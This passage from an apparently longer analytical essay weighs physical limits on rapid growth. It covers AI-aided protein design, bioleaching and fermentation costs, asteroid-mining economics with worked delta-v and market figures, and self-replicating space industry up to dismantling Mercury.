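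Anthropic's Claude models had a higher success rate with more help from specialised software. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports successful designs for 14 of 15 targets, each of which would once have taken a specialist weeks or months. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound to their targets. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) says the work took 12,500 hours on H100 chips and probably more than $100,000 of laboratory testing. If an H100 costs $2 or $3 an hour, computing and testing together cost roughly $400 per successful protein.

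### From a protein that binds to a machine that manufactures

A binding protein only has to stick to its target, and Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, points out that it may leave the target's activity unchanged. An enzyme must also guide a reaction and release the product, repeatedly. In 2025 the biochemist David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch to split a common type of chemical bond. The best were about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme, though on a test molecule that splits easily.

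Making a useful material usually takes several enzymes working in sequence inside a cell, and the cell has to stay alive while much of its food goes into the product. Researchers spent around 150 person-years getting yeast to make the starting material for artemisinin, a malaria drug. A superintelligence could probably shorten such projects greatly, because much of the effort goes into choosing what to try next.

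A machine that copies itself is even more complicated. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, the fewest of any cell known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did, although the cell needed most of them to grow well. The bacteria doubled in number about every three hours, but only in a broth that supplied many of their building blocks.

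AI can also reduce the cost of making proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 chose the experiments. The laboratory cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%, but optimised the process for only one fluorescent protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that when the team tried twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

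### Copper from bacteria

Mining companies already use bacteria on a large scale. In bioleaching, they pile crushed ore into heaps and trickle acid through it. Bacteria in the heap get energy by converting dissolved iron to a more reactive form, which then frees copper from the ore. For the mineral chalcocite, the two steps are roughly

4Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4H⁺ → 4Fe³⁺ + 2H₂O

Cu₂S + 4Fe³⁺ → 2Cu²⁺ + 4Fe²⁺ + S

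The second reaction returns the iron to its original form, so the bacteria can use it again. Workers collect the copper solution, purify it and plate out the metal with an electric current, which takes about 2 megawatt-hours per ton. The method avoids both smelting and grinding the rock to powder, so it can make poor ore worth mining.

Most estimates of bioleaching's share of world copper production fall between 10% and 20%, or roughly two to five million tons a year. Bioleaching is the best example of organisms relieving a metal shortage, but it is slow. The bacteria can double in less than a day, but extracting most of the copper from a heap of ore often takes a year or more because acid and oxygen have to seep into the rock. If the economy doubled every year, miners would have to pile up twice as much ore as current demand required, since demand would double before the copper came out.

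Bioleaching also works poorly on chalcopyrite, the mineral that contains most of the world's copper, because a coating forms on its surface and slows the reaction. In December 2025, after about 30 years of research, the mining company Rio Tinto produced its first copper from a bacterial process intended for this mineral, at a mine in Arizona. Better microbes and chemistry could make bioleaching work on a lot more ore.

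### Silk and the cost of fermentation

Spider silk shows how hard it can be to turn a known protein into a bulk material. Spiders are difficult to farm because they eat one another, so companies put silk genes into microbes. The genes are long and repetitive, and microbes struggle to make the full protein. In 2018 a group at Washington University in St. Louis overcame this by joining shorter proteins and spun fibres about as strong as natural silk.

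Commercial production has remained small. The American company Bolt Threads sold 50 silk neckties for $314 each in 2017 and later turned to cosmetic ingredients. The Japanese company Spiber redesigned its protein because natural spider silk shrinks when wet, and built a plant in Thailand to produce up to about 500 tons of it a year. The world uses more than 120 million tons of textile fibre a year.

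Fermentation, growing microbes in tanks to make a product, can be cheap when the product is simple. Producers make roughly 90 million tons of fuel ethanol a year and sell it for about 60 cents a kilogram. Citric acid costs one or two dollars a kilogram. Crude industrial enzymes cost closer to $10 a kilogram to make, and purified antibodies for medicine cost tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram. Yeast needs little oxygen to make ethanol and releases the ethanol into the liquid, where distillation can separate it. Making proteins usually requires well-aerated tanks and more purification.

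In an aerated tank, oxygen supply often limits output more than how fast the microbes can double. A large tank can dissolve about 150 millimoles of oxygen per litre each hour, and growing a gram of bacteria on sugar uses about 24 millimoles, so the tank can produce about 6 grams of cells per litre each hour. Once it holds 50 grams per litre, the cells can double only every five or six hours, even if they could double in 20 minutes with enough oxygen. Increasing output would then require more tanks, compressors and cooling equipment, which the cells cannot make, rather than faster-growing cells.

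The British company ICI built perhaps the largest such tank around 1980, with a volume of about 1,500 cubic metres. It was meant to make some 50,000 tons of bacterial protein a year for animal feed. The process worked, but soya was cheaper, and ICI eventually closed the plant.

Even if tanks were plentiful, the sugar needed to feed the microbes would limit the production of bulk protein materials. Making a kilogram of protein takes roughly 5 kilograms of sugar, which costs about $2, while a kilogram of common plastic sells for around $1. Replacing the 400 million tons of plastic the world makes each year with protein would take two billion tons of sugar, about eleven times current production.

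Some bacteria can live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, so feeding them would not require farmland. In 2024 the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a plant that can grow 160 tons of such bacteria a year for food. But making the hydrogen takes a lot of electricity. If electrolysis is 70% efficient and the bacteria store 45% of the hydrogen's energy, a kilogram of dry cells takes about 60 megajoules. That is nearly as much as the best plants use to make a kilogram of aluminium, and at least four times as much as a modern blast furnace uses to make a kilogram of iron.

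## Asteroid mining

Asteroid mining would add to the supply of elements, which cells and atomically precise machines can only rearrange. It could relieve shortages of a few very rare metals, such as platinum and iridium. It would barely increase the supply of copper or steel on Earth, because an economy uses millions of tons of them, but it might supply both to industry in space.

### What asteroids are made of

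Most of what researchers know about asteroid chemistry comes from meteorites, which are mostly pieces of asteroids. Mining companies are interested in the platinum-group metals: platinum, palladium, rhodium, ruthenium, iridium and osmium. These metals are rare in the Earth's crust because they dissolve in molten iron and sank with it to the core when the planet was young. Some asteroids also melted and formed iron cores, and later collisions broke them open. The pieces of core that reach the Earth are iron meteorites, which the American Museum of Natural History's *Metal meteorites* describes as mostly iron with 5 to 12% nickel.

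One part per million (ppm) is a gram per ton.

| Asteroid type | Closest meteorites | Platinum-group metals (ppm) | Other useful contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (metallic) | Iron meteorites, some mixed with rock | 15 to 108 if pure metal | Iron, nickel, cobalt |
| S (stony) | Ordinary chondrites | About 3 to 5 | Iron, magnesium, silicon |
| C (carbonaceous) | Carbonaceous chondrites | About 3 | Water, carbon |
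| Ore on Earth, for comparison | | 1 to 7 | |

The figures for metallic asteroids and for ore leave out the richest tenth and the poorest tenth. They come from *Precious and structural metals on asteroids* (Cannon, Gialich and Acain, 2022), which compiled hundreds of measurements of iron meteorites and found a median of 41 ppm, about ten times that of ore on Earth, and a realistic maximum of around 230 ppm. Earlier estimates exceeded 300 ppm because researchers had measured only the iridium and assumed that the other metals rose in proportion. Platinum, ruthenium and rhodium don't rise in proportion in the most iridium-rich meteorites, and palladium falls. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company that Gialich runs, paid for the work, but the correction makes asteroids look less valuable.

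Even 41 ppm assumes an asteroid of solid metal, and Cannon and colleagues think such a body may not exist. Density and radar measurements suggest that many M-type asteroids mix metal with rock. Nobody knows how to measure an asteroid's platinum content from a distance. The best evidence about a large M-type asteroid should come from NASA's Psyche spacecraft, which launched in October 2023. According to *metals from asteroids* (Sarfo, 2023), it should reach the asteroid Psyche in mid-2029.

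Stony asteroids may be better targets than their low average concentration of platinum-group metals suggests, because nearly all of these metals sit in small grains of metal. One common class of stony meteorite is about 16% metallic iron, so if the whole rock contains 5 ppm of platinum-group metals, the grains must contain about 30 ppm. Miners might be able to extract the grains with magnets. But *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* (Trigo-Rodríguez, Grèbol-Tomàs et al., 2025) warns that impacts have often cemented the metal and rock together.

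They also argue that mining companies have overlooked carbonaceous asteroids as a source of metals and rare earths. The case for rare earths looks weak, because a ton of carbonaceous meteorite contains about half a gram of neodymium, whereas a ton of ordinary continental rock contains about 25 grams. Water, heat and molten rock have concentrated elements into ores on Earth over billions of years, but most asteroids have undergone little of this. Of the 83 elements Cannon and colleagues compared, only 11 were at least about as concentrated in any meteorite as in ore on Earth: the six platinum-group metals, iron, nickel, cobalt, magnesium and oxygen. Most of the others were more than a hundred times as concentrated in Earth's ores.

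### Why an asteroid isn't worth quintillions of dollars

Large valuations of asteroids date back to at least 1962, when US vice president Lyndon Johnson predicted that people would one day tow home an asteroid holding "billions of dollars' worth" of metals (quoted in Russell and Mokal, 2024). News reports now often value the asteroid Psyche at $10 quintillion, tens of thousands of times the world's yearly economic output.

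The figure for Psyche's value comes from multiplying the asteroid's estimated iron by the price of iron on Earth. Psyche weighs about 23 million billion tons, and miners dig up about 2.4 billion tons of iron ore a year, so the asteroid would last roughly ten million years at that rate. Nobody would pay today's price for so much metal, and the calculation also ignores the cost of fetching it. The same method would value the Earth's core, also mostly iron and nickel, at more than 80,000 times as much as Psyche.

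A more useful question is how many asteroids contain ore, meaning material that a company could mine at a profit. The astronomer Martin Elvis made a rough estimate for platinum-group metals by multiplying a series of fractions. In Elvis (2013), in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, about 20,000 near-Earth asteroids are at least 100 metres wide. Around 4% are metallic, half of those are rich enough, and 2.5% are easy enough to reach:

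20,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 10 asteroids

Elvis assumes that engineers can mine every asteroid that passes these tests, so in that respect ten is an upper limit. But the estimate is very sensitive to how far a mining ship can travel. A ship with a moderately longer range would raise it to about 100.

A metallic asteroid 100 metres wide would weigh about 2.4 million tons. At the 10 ppm that Elvis assumes, it would contain 24 tons of platinum-group metals, worth $1.2 billion at the prices of the time. At the 41 ppm median, it would contain nearly 100 tons.

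### A return trip in numbers

The difficulty of reaching an asteroid depends mainly on delta-v, the total change of speed that a spacecraft's engines must provide, rather than on distance, because the spacecraft coasts for most of the way. From low Earth orbit, matching course with a known near-Earth asteroid takes a delta-v of between 3.8 and 28 kilometres per second, with a median of 6.65. Elvis sets the limit for mining at 4.5 kilometres per second.

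For engines that burn hydrogen and oxygen, with exhaust at 4.5 kilometres per second, Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation becomes

mass before burn / mass after burn = e^(Δv / 4.5)

Suppose a company wants to bring home 10 tons of platinum-group metals, in a ship that weighs 10 tons empty, and to leave another 10 tons of mining equipment at the asteroid. Suppose too that the trip home takes only 1.5 kilometres per second, because the atmosphere does most of the braking. The calculation runs backwards from the landing:

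1. The ship and its cargo weigh 20 tons on arrival at the Earth. The mass ratio for the trip home is e^(1.5/4.5), or 1.4, so they must weigh 28 tons when they leave the asteroid. Eight of those tons are propellant.
2. On the way out, the ship carries no cargo, but it does carry the mining equipment and the propellant for the return. It therefore reaches the asteroid weighing 28 tons.
3. The mass ratio for the outward trip is e^(4.5/4.5), or 2.72, so the ship must weigh 76 tons in low Earth orbit.

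At $3,000 a kilogram, roughly the low end of current prices, launching 76 tons would cost about $230 million. The cargo might sell for around $600 million, so launch costs alone don't rule out the mission. For an asteroid at the median delta-v, the same ship would have to weigh about 122 tons in orbit. Ion engines expel propellant at several times the speed and so need much less of it, but their low thrust makes the trip longer.

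Mining is the harder part. At a concentration of 41 ppm, 10 tons of platinum-group metals are spread through 244,000 tons of asteroid. To extract them in a year, the equipment would have to process about 670 tons, or 67 times its own weight, every day, with no one there to repair it.

Waiting for the right alignment takes time as well. An asteroid that orbits the Sun in 1.2 years returns to the same alignment with the Earth only once every six years, and one that orbits in 1.1 years does so only once every eleven. The asteroids that take the least delta-v to reach tend to have orbits like the Earth's, so good chances to visit any one of them can be rare.

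### From grams to the first mining company

Spacecraft have so far brought home less than 130 grams of asteroid. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020, at a cost of roughly a quarter of a billion dollars. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121 grams from Bennu in 2023 for $1.2 billion, according to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*. The OSIRIS-REx sample cost about $10 million a gram, while platinum-group metals sell for around $60 a gram. These figures don't show what mining would cost, because both were scientific missions to carbonaceous asteroids and neither tried to collect as much as possible. Nobody has tested asteroid mining at anything near a useful scale.

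AstroForge, founded in California in 2022, is trying to mine asteroids cheaply. *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) describes its plan. A spacecraft would clamp itself to a metallic asteroid with magnets, because drilling would push a weightless ship away. Lasers would vaporise the surface, an onboard refinery would separate the platinum-group metals, and the ship would bring home a concentrate at least 60% pure.

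Vaporising metal takes a lot of energy, at least 7.5 megajoules for a kilogram of iron. If all 10 tons of mining equipment in the example were solar panels producing 150 watts per kilogram, and the lasers wasted no energy, they could vaporise about 6,300 tons of metal a year. That would yield about 260 kilograms of platinum-group metals, worth about $16 million, a fifteenth of the launch cost. A profitable mission would need a far richer asteroid, many years of operation or a method that uses less energy. One possible method is to treat the metal with carbon monoxide, which turns iron and nickel into gases and leaves the platinum-group metals behind.

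AstroForge has not yet tested its refinery in space. It launched a small satellite, Brokkr-1, to try this in April 2023. Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission* reports that the company took 20 days to get a signal from it. A magnetic field from the refinery then disturbed the satellite's orientation, and its solar panels did not open until September. The company had found the magnetic problem before launch but chose to fly anyway. It never managed to switch the refinery on (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

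The company's next spacecraft, Odin, cost only $3.5 million. It launched in February 2025 to fly past 2022 OB5, an asteroid about 100 metres wide that may be metallic. Controllers soon lost contact, and AstroForge gave up on the mission on 6 March. Its best guesses are that the solar panels failed to open properly or that Odin was tumbling and couldn't point its antennas at the Earth.

The third spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, has not flown. AstroForge finished assembling it in June 2026 and planned to launch it by the end of the year, on the same rocket as IM-3, a lunar lander built by Intuitive Machines. In November, Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reported that NASA lists IM-3's launch for early 2027, and Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* (2026) gives a target of March or April.

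DeepSpace-2 weighs 200 kilograms and should cost less than $10.5 million including launch, according to Orange County Business Journal's *AstroForge Prepares Second Asteroid Mission* (2026). It will swing past the Moon and travel to one of about 28 candidate asteroids, which Aerospace America says will take three to nine months. The mission's main purpose is to show that the spacecraft works. DeepSpace-2 will also try to photograph the asteroid, and may try to land on it or at least crash into it. Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* reports that Gialich wants to start mining missions before the end of the decade.

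AstroForge claims on its website that asteroid mining would earn margins of about 85%, against 7% for platinum-group mines on Earth. The 85% figure relies on forecast costs, because the company has never refined metal in space. The website also claims that one asteroid could supply the Earth for 200 years. At the median concentration of 41 ppm, a metallic asteroid would need to be nearly a kilometre wide to do this. One the size of 2022 OB5 would supply about three months of world demand.

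### What cheap platinum would do to the market

World mines produced only about 170 tons of platinum and 190 tons of palladium in 2024, so a successful asteroid miner could soon affect prices. Nachtrieb and Smith built a model to find out when prices would fall. In the model, the United States and other small producers have high costs, South Africa and Russia have medium costs, and asteroid miners have low costs. Asteroid mining starts very small and attracts new investment whenever its profit margin exceeds the industry norm of about 10%. At each moment, the model finds the price at which supply equals demand.

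Their simplified version, which holds demand at 400 tons a year, gives these figures:

| | Today | Peak of the transition | After the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per ton | $60 million | $60 million | $11 million |
| Average cost per ton | $54 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| Industry profit per year | $2.4 billion | $19.2 billion | $0.44 billion |

The price stays high for a long time because it has to cover the costs of the most expensive mine whose output buyers still need. As long as buyers need mines on Earth, asteroid miners can charge that price even though their own costs are lower. High profits attract competitors, who drive the American mines out of business first and later those in South Africa and Russia. The price approaches the cost of asteroid mining only when asteroids supply nearly the whole market. The large profits therefore go to companies that arrive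 early. In the full simulation, the lower price also creates new uses, so buyers end up with much more metal than today.

The eightfold rise in profit is probably an overestimate. If mines on Earth spend $54 million a ton and asteroid miners spend $10 million, an average cost of $12 million means asteroids already supply about 95% of the market. The last mines open on Earth would be the cheapest to run, and they could stay in business at prices well below $60 million a ton.

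The more serious weakness is that Nachtrieb and Smith assume the low cost of asteroid mining rather than derive it. Their figure is $10 million a ton, or $10,000 a kilogram, but launch alone costs $23,000 per kilogram of metal in the return trip above. Launch prices would have to fall below about $1,300 per kilogram launched to bring launch costs under $10,000 per kilogram of metal, and the ship and the mining would add to that. Reusing the equipment for several cargoes would help. The model is good evidence that cheap asteroid metal would take over the market gradually and enrich the first sellers, but it isn't evidence that the metal will be cheap.

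### Which shortages it could relieve on Earth

The 10-ton cargo would be a large delivery of platinum-group metals and a trivial delivery of almost anything else.

| Material | World mine output (tons a year) | 10-ton cargoes needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum and palladium | 360 | 36 |
| Cobalt | 170,000 | 17,000 |
| Nickel | 2.7 million | 270,000 |
| Copper | 23 million | 2.3 million |
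| Iron ore | 2.4 billion | 240 million |

Iridium is the most promising case. It makes up a seventh of the platinum-group metals in primitive meteorites. If it made up the same share of the cargo, one mission would deliver 1.4 tons, about two months of world production. Mining about 30 metallic asteroids, each 100 metres wide, would be an enormous project, but it could supply enough iridium for a terawatt of acid electrolyzers, which would need 50 years of world production.

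Copper is at the other extreme. Binder's solar grid would need 884 million tons of it at one petawatt, or 88 million cargoes. SpaceX's Starship, a reusable rocket still in development, might be able to land about 50 tons at a time, which would reduce this to 18 million landings. Asteroids also contain little copper. Meteorites typically have around 100 ppm, about a fiftieth of the concentration in today's copper ore. Cannon and colleagues estimate that all near-Earth asteroids have a combined volume of about 5,000 cubic kilometres. At two tons per cubic metre, they would weigh 10 trillion tons and contain perhaps a billion tons of copper. Supplying the grid would therefore mean taking apart nearly every near-Earth asteroid to get about as much copper as miners already hold in reserves.

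Nickel is plentiful in metallic asteroids, but it sells for around $15 a kilogram. Even at a launch price of $200 a kilogram, far below today's, the return trip described above would cost about $1,500 per kilogram delivered. Cannon and colleagues call returning iron, nickel or cobalt to Earth a "non-starter".

### Using water and metal in space

Asteroid material is worth much more in space than on Earth, because there it can replace material that a rocket would have to lift from the ground. Water is the most likely first product. Spacecraft crews need it, and electricity can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel.

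Elvis estimates that some carbonaceous asteroids are a fifth water, and that thousands of those at least 18 metres wide could be worth mining. One of that size would hold about 236 tons of water. When launching a kilogram to low orbit cost $10,000, a company could have sold the water there for half as much and earned $1.2 billion. At $3,000 per kilogram, selling it for half the launch price would earn about $350 million. Cheaper rockets make asteroids easier to reach, but they also lower the price a company can charge for the water. Asteroid water has a greater advantage farther from the Earth. In geostationary orbit, where many communications satellites work, it would be worth about twice as much as in low orbit.

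Making fuel at an asteroid would also make return trips easier. If the ship in the earlier example could make its 8 tons of return propellant on arrival, it would weigh 54 tons in low orbit instead of 76. Metallic asteroids probably have little water, though, so the fuel for a platinum mission might have to come from somewhere else.

Finding customers is difficult because few spacecraft can use water or hydrogen as fuel. The company Karman+ plans to be its own first customer. The Space Review describes the company's design for a space tug that would run on asteroid water and keep ageing satellites in position. Karman+ hopes to launch its first mission in 2027 for less than $17 million. That mission would only try to dig up a few kilograms of asteroid material and would not bring any back.

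Metal for use in space could matter more in the long run, and Cannon and colleagues expect it to become more valuable than platinum for sale on Earth. Iron, magnesium and aluminium could go into large frames, and silicon into solar panels. Except for metallic iron, these elements are mostly bound to oxygen, and freeing them would take a lot of energy. But the supply is huge. Miners could eventually use the whole of a small asteroid, because small asteroids have weak gravity and are often loose rubble, whereas on the Moon they could reach only a thin outer layer. The main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, contains about 100,000 times as much accessible material as the near-Earth asteroids.

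None of this metal would directly relieve a shortage on Earth. It could help indirectly if factories in space used it to supply Earth with something that has no mass, such as electricity beamed down from solar panels or the results of computation. Demand for the metal would be greatest if the factories could also copy themselves.

### What AI would change

Advanced AI would help most with prospecting and engineering. It could search telescope data for metallic asteroids that are easy to reach, though spacecraft would still have to visit them to measure their platinum. Cheap expert labour from AI would make those visits affordable, because much of the cost of a spacecraft comes from designing, building and testing it. At $10.5 million each, scouts like DeepSpace-2 could visit all 28 of AstroForge's candidates for about $290 million, a quarter of what OSIRIS-REx cost. Better design and testing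 might also have prevented the ordinary engineering problems that Brokkr-1 and Odin had.

Mining would also need spacecraft that can operate without people, because signals can take minutes to reach an asteroid and controllers couldn't supervise hundreds of machines by hand. AstroForge is developing software called Solo to run its spacecraft. Wall reports that on DeepSpace-2, Solo will make decisions that engineers can check but the spacecraft won't carry out. Solo will then control a later mission, Autonomy-1, in Earth orbit in 2027, and the company intends to send it no commands after launch. That would be a useful test, but flying a satellite is much simpler than running a refinery that handles hundreds of tons of metal a day.

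A superintelligence could choose better routes and build better engines, but it could not change the orbits, so favourable alignments would still come years apart for many of the easiest targets. The trips would still take months.

Launching also takes energy, which matters more for some metals than others. Starship would burn roughly 500 megajoules of methane for each kilogram it put into low orbit. For the 76-ton ship, that is about 4 gigajoules per kilogram of metal returned to Earth. Producing a kilogram of platinum on Earth takes roughly 200 gigajoules, so the launch energy would be only about 2% of that. Producing a kilogram of copper takes only about 50 megajoules, so launch alone would take about 80 times as much energy as producing the copper on Earth.

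Fast growth would make long trips more expensive. In an economy that doubles every year, capital invested on Earth would grow eightfold during a three-year mission. A company that spent $500 million on the mission would need to bring back $4 billion worth of metal to do as well, but the 10-ton cargo would sell for only $600 million at today's prices. Investors would have little reason to mine asteroids to supply Earth until growth slowed, unless a shortage of a material such as iridium had pushed its price many times higher.

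## Self-replicating industry in space

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials and energy. If one worked in space, a single shipment of machinery could eventually grow into an industry larger than the Earth's. Living cells show that self-replication is physically possible. The hard part is making every component, including computer chips, from local rock.

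### Von Neumann's machine and the problem of closure

John von Neumann, whose growth calculation Binder uses, also asked what a machine would need in order to copy itself. Some people thought it impossible, because the machine would have to contain a description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains how von Neumann's design avoids this. The machine lives in a "sea" of spare parts and works in three steps:

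1. It follows instructions on a memory tape, picking up parts and joining them until it has built a second machine with a blank tape.
2. It copies its own tape onto the blank one.
3. It switches the new machine on.

The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine simply duplicates it, much as a cell duplicates its DNA.

A self-replicating factory on the Moon would have to make or import all its parts, including motors and chips. Closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make, usually measured by weight. A factory with 95% closure makes 95 tons of each 100-ton copy and imports the other five.

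Raising closure means adding machines, which have parts of their own. If each part requires r new parts on average, the total grows by a factor of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Making the parts on the original list requires more machines, which need parts of their own. If each round of additions is r times the size of the last, the finished design is ten times as large as the original list when r is 0.9 and a hundred times as large when r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the design never stops growing. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a system that does this is possible at some size, but nobody knows the smallest size that would work.

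### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would unfold into a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up soil, chemical plants would extract the elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year.

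The argument for self-replicating machinery was that it would increase production faster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts an earlier NASA estimate that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, while machinery that copied itself would need less than 20 years.

The figures of 100 tons and one year were starting assumptions. The group then estimated each subsystem's mass and got a total of 63 to 146 tons, which was very rough but consistent with those assumptions. The design would have enough energy. Its 1.7 megawatts, running half the time, would supply about 270 megajoules per kilogram of output, nearly four times what the best plants use to make a kilogram of aluminium.

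The choice of elements matters more. If a tenth of the factory is aluminium, which makes up 6.8% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, supplying that aluminium takes 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery at the study's 93% extraction efficiency. If 1% of the factory were copper, supplying the copper would take about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, because the soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper. The designers therefore chose aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt. Their 18-element factory needs 45 tons of soil per ton of machinery to supply all its own materials. A factory using all 84 elements found in American industry would need nearly 3,000 tons.

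A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. Earlier studies estimated that space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure. The missing "vitamin parts" included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The 1980 design sets aside about three tons for making electronics, but one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines weighs more than the entire seed. NASA's new leadership declined to fund the plan.

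### Why a few imported parts soon dominate

Importing 5% of a factory is easy for the first copy, but the imports have to double whenever the factory does. The table assumes a 100-ton seed factory that doubles every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machinery (tons) | 100 | 51,200 | 52 million | 54 billion |
| Imports at 5% (tons) | 5 | 2,560 | 2.6 million | 2.7 billion |
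| Imports at 0.1% (tons) | 0.1 | 51 | 52,000 | 54 million |

Landing a kilogram on the Moon requires launching about four kilograms to low Earth orbit. At $3,000 per kilogram launched, imports in year 20 would cost about $31 trillion at the 5% level and over $600 billion even at the 0.1% level.

If Earth could send only 1,000 tons of electronics a year, the factory that imports 5% would stop doubling in the ninth year and could then add at most 20,000 tons annually. Cutting the imported share tenfold would allow only 3.3 more doublings. In the long run, a factory that has to import anything can grow only as fast as its supplier, so a chip shortage on Earth would also cause one in space.

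*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out that a fully closed factory would have to be heavier because it would need more kinds of manufacturing. It therefore makes sense to import the difficult parts while the factory is small and learn to make them before it grows large.

### Starting with crude machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan, first published in 2013, that uses this strategy. The first shipment would be 7.7 tons of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots, and it could not copy itself. It would build cruder machines from poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, and each later generation would improve on the last. The shipment is much smaller than the NASA seed partly because Earth supplies its electronics,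 which make up about 5% of its weight.

In a model by Metzger and colleagues, lunar industry would make 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. In the cheapest version, 12 tons of shipments over about 20 years grow into 156 tons of industry with 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tons grow into 40,000 tons with 100,000 robots. When they reran the model without local chip production, imports grew exponentially.

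The results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. In the model, each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, since the factory has to copy them as well. Casting most of the metal parts in moulds would probably be faster. If the factory had only enough sunlight to run 40% of the time instead of 70%, it would end up less than a tenth as large.

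### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, apply the same kind of growth to a whole planet. They want enough energy to launch probes to other galaxies, and propose to get it from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Mercury would supply the material through a feedback loop:

1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
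2. The panels power mines and electric launchers that throw rock and metal into space.
3. Factories turn half of this material into collectors.
4. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which lets the launchers lift more.

The plan assumes that a third of the sunlight striking the collectors reaches Mercury as useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that each load takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

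The energy needed to pull a uniform sphere apart against its own gravity is

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For Mercury this comes to about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so its total output would cover the cost in about 80 minutes. With the assumed efficiencies the job takes 30 times as much sunlight, or about 40 hours of the Sun's output.

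Collectors also repay their energy quickly. Each square metre weighs 3.9 kilograms and requires lifting twice that from Mercury, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Including the other nine-tenths of the energy, it costs about 700 megajoules. In orbit it delivers 3,000 watts, so its payback time is less than three days. The five-year delay therefore controls the pace. The equation used earlier for construction delays, g = k e^(−gτ), gives these approximate doubling times:

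| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 8.5 months |
| Ten times the energy per collector | 13.5 months |
| Ten-year delay | 15 months |
| One-year delay | 2.3 months |

Doubling the delay for processing the material and placing the collectors slows growth more than a tenfold underestimate of the energy required. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious figure for this delay, but nobody has done either step on any scale.

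Heat is a more serious problem. If the launchers lifted the whole planet over four years and released waste heat equal only to the energy needed for lifting, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 7,600 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate that heat away. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* notes that even the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K, and concludes that the work would take decades to millennia longer. At 2,000 K, near the melting point of much of Mercury's rock, radiating the same heat would take about 840 years.

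A lighter swarm avoids most of this difficulty. The figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre comes from spreading half of Mercury over the whole sphere, and a collector could be much lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by struts. Enough film to surround the Sun would weigh 0.1% as much as Mercury. Even if half the mined material were waste, radiating away the heat from lifting it would take less than three years at 2,000 K, or about 45 years at 1,000 K. Struts and power equipment would add to the mass and therefore the time. Builders could also use asteroids, which have weak gravity and plenty of surface to radiate heat, though sunlight in the main belt is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury.

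Even a swarm covering a millionth of the sphere would deliver about seven million times the world's present power use. People would have to use nearly all of that power away from the Earth to avoid overheating the planet.

The need for closure, meaning that the system can make all of its own parts, is harder to avoid. The plan assumes that machines can eventually do any task that people can, and cites NASA's lunar factory as a precedent. Even at one gram of imported chips per ton of collectors, the original swarm would need 165 trillion tons of imported chips.

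### What AI labour would supply

Abundant AI labour would remove one of the main costs in Metzger and colleagues' plan, the growing staff on Earth who operate the robots by remote control. It might also reduce the need for advanced chips on the Moon. Radio signals take only about 2.5 seconds to go there and back, so computers on Earth could do most of the computation while simple local chips controlled the motors. This would not work at Mercury or in the asteroid belt, where signals take minutes.

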